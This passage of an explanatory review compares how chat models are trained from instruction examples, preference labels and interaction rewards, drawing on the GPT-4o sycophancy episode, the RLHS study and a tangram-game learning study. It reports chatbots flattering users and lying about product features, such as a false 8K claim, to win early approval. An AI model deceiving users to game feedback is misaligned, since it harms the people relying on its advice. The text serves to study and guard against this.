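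The usual tests missed the problem, as offline evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive results. In its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

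Thumbs-up ratings come from people who took part in the conversation and differ from pairwise preference labels, so the episode is a warning about interaction rewards as well as RLHF. A user's approval is a real outcome of a conversation, but users can give it before they know whether the advice was any good.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested a way to get feedback later. RLHS stands for reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A simulated user talks to a chatbot, makes a decision and sees a simulated result before judging the chatbot. Liang and colleagues describe the difference between early and late feedback in terms of two expected values:

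$$V_{\text{foresight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim b(\cdot \mid z)}[U(s)], \qquad V_{\text{hindsight}} = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P_W}[U(s)].$$

$U(s)$ is the value of the outcome to the user if the true situation is $s$. The user's beliefs $b$ depend on $z$, their state of mind after the conversation, so the chatbot can raise the first value by making the user too optimistic. The second value uses a world model $P_W$, which predicts outcomes without relying on what the chatbot said.

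Suppose a customer needs a television with 8K resolution, but the shop has none. Buying a suitable television would be worth 0.8, buying an unsuitable one −1, and buying nothing 0. A chatbot falsely says that one model has 8K, and the customer is 90% sure that this is true. The customer therefore expects the purchase to be worth 0.9 × 0.8 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.62, but its actual value is −1. An honest reply that leads to no purchase would score lower than the lie if the customer gave feedback before discovering the truth, but higher if they gave it afterwards.

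Liang and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to make the judgements and predict the results. They trained smaller Llama chatbots with either early feedback, which they call RLHF, or feedback given in hindsight. With early feedback, the simulated users' satisfaction rose during training while the value of their purchases fell.

Liang and colleagues then tested two 8-billion-parameter chatbots with 200 people, who each shopped for a product with a required feature. Buyers rated the chatbot before and after learning whether the product had the feature, and then chose whether to keep the product. The researchers valued a suitable purchase at the lowest price of a suitable product divided by the price paid, an unsuitable purchase at −1, and no purchase at 0.

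| Result with people | Trained on early feedback | Trained on feedback in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the decision | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

People rated the chatbots almost equally before they knew the result, so an ordinary satisfaction survey would have missed a large difference in how well the chatbots served them.

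This is one of the fairest comparisons available, because both chatbots had the same starting model, training algorithm and human test. But the version called RLHF was trained on a model's preferences rather than people's. The shopping was also artificial: participants were given a requirement instead of choosing one, read replies generated in advance and faced no consequences for a bad purchase. And most conversations have no product list that could be used to check whether the advice was good.

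Liang and colleagues argue that even an inaccurate world model removes the chatbot's incentive to mislead users about results, because the model's errors don't depend on what the chatbot claims. Training on wrong predictions could still lead the chatbot to give bad advice. RLHS therefore addresses one cause of deception and works best where a simulator can predict what will happen.

### Learning from real users' reactions

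Developers can avoid many of the errors of simulation by training a model on the reactions of its actual users. Someone who gets a bad reply may rephrase the request or write "not again", which provides feedback without a rating. Chen, Gul and colleagues (2024), in *Retrospective Learning from Interactions*, tested whether a model could improve from such reactions.

In the game, a person described three to five target shapes from a set of ten, and a model had to select them. The shapes were tangrams, abstract figures that one player might call a bat and another a spaceship. The person could correct the model during the game, which failed if the model hadn't selected exactly the target shapes within 20 turns.

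The model had 8 billion parameters and could process both images and text. It first trained on 25 games between people. After each round of new games, the original version of the model read the conversations and labelled each action positive or negative based on what the person said next. This labelling model had no access to the shapes or to information about which were correct. The best version of the method fine-tuned the player on the actions labelled positive.

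Over six rounds, the share of games won rose from 31% to 82%. The people playing might have learned to give better instructions, so Chen and colleagues also brought back the untrained player in the last round. It won 33% of its games, which suggests that nearly all the improvement came from training. People playing with each other won every game.

Reinforcement learning on both positive and negative labels worked less well. A positive reaction identifies a good selection, while a negative one rules out only one of many. A person's reaction is informative here partly because each turn has a fairly clear result. Chen and colleagues warn that their model learned only this game and probably got worse at other tasks.

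Ordinary conversations give less reliable signals. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) studied users' reactions in two large collections of chat logs. Training on the content of users' complaints, and not only on whether users were dissatisfied, improved answers to short questions in one benchmark but not to the longer, more complex requests in WildBench.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) reports that combining users' comments with their earlier conversations improved performance for individual users over strong baselines, including on reasoning tasks. The experiments trained on a fixed collection of conversations, so they didn't test the paper's prediction of major gains from a deployed model that keeps learning from its users.

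A system that learns from conversations that happen anyway could save the cost of hiring labellers. Chen and colleagues had to pay people to play, and spent \$11,180 on 7,230 games, or about \$1.55 per game. They didn't compare this with the cost of reaching the same success rate through preference labels.

The savings come with a loss of privacy. A long chat history can help an assistant learn what someone wants, but it may also contain details of their health, work or family. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* leaves privacy-preserving personalisation to future work. Shaikh and colleagues note that an assistant that asks many questions may lead people to disclose sensitive information, so rewarding a model for asking questions could add to the problem.

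Learning from users also exposes them to the model's mistakes. In the first round of the tangram game, the model failed more than two thirds of the time. That failure rate is harmless in a shape-selection game but would be unacceptable for medical advice. Chen and colleagues warn that malicious users could train the model to repeat harmful answers by praising them.

### The three methods side by side

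Developers usually combine these methods. Most models trained by interaction start with instruction tuning, and many interaction rewards include an LLM judge. The table compares what each method contributes.

| | Instruction tuning | RLHF | Interaction rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Source of the signal** | Example replies by people or other models | People's choices between replies | A program, partner or LLM judge assessing how an interaction turned out |
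| **What it can take into account** | What a good reply looks like | Qualities a labeller notices, including tone | Later turns and results, if the reward includes them |
| **Main cost** | Writing or generating good examples | Hiring labellers | Simulating conversations, or protecting real users |
| **Typical failure** | Copying a style without learning when to use it | Favouring replies that look good immediately | Adapting to an unrealistic partner or an incomplete measure of success |
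| **Evidence from people** | Some gains in small conversation studies | Strong for preferences between single replies, weak for later results | Clear gains in a few narrow tasks, small or mixed gains in chat |
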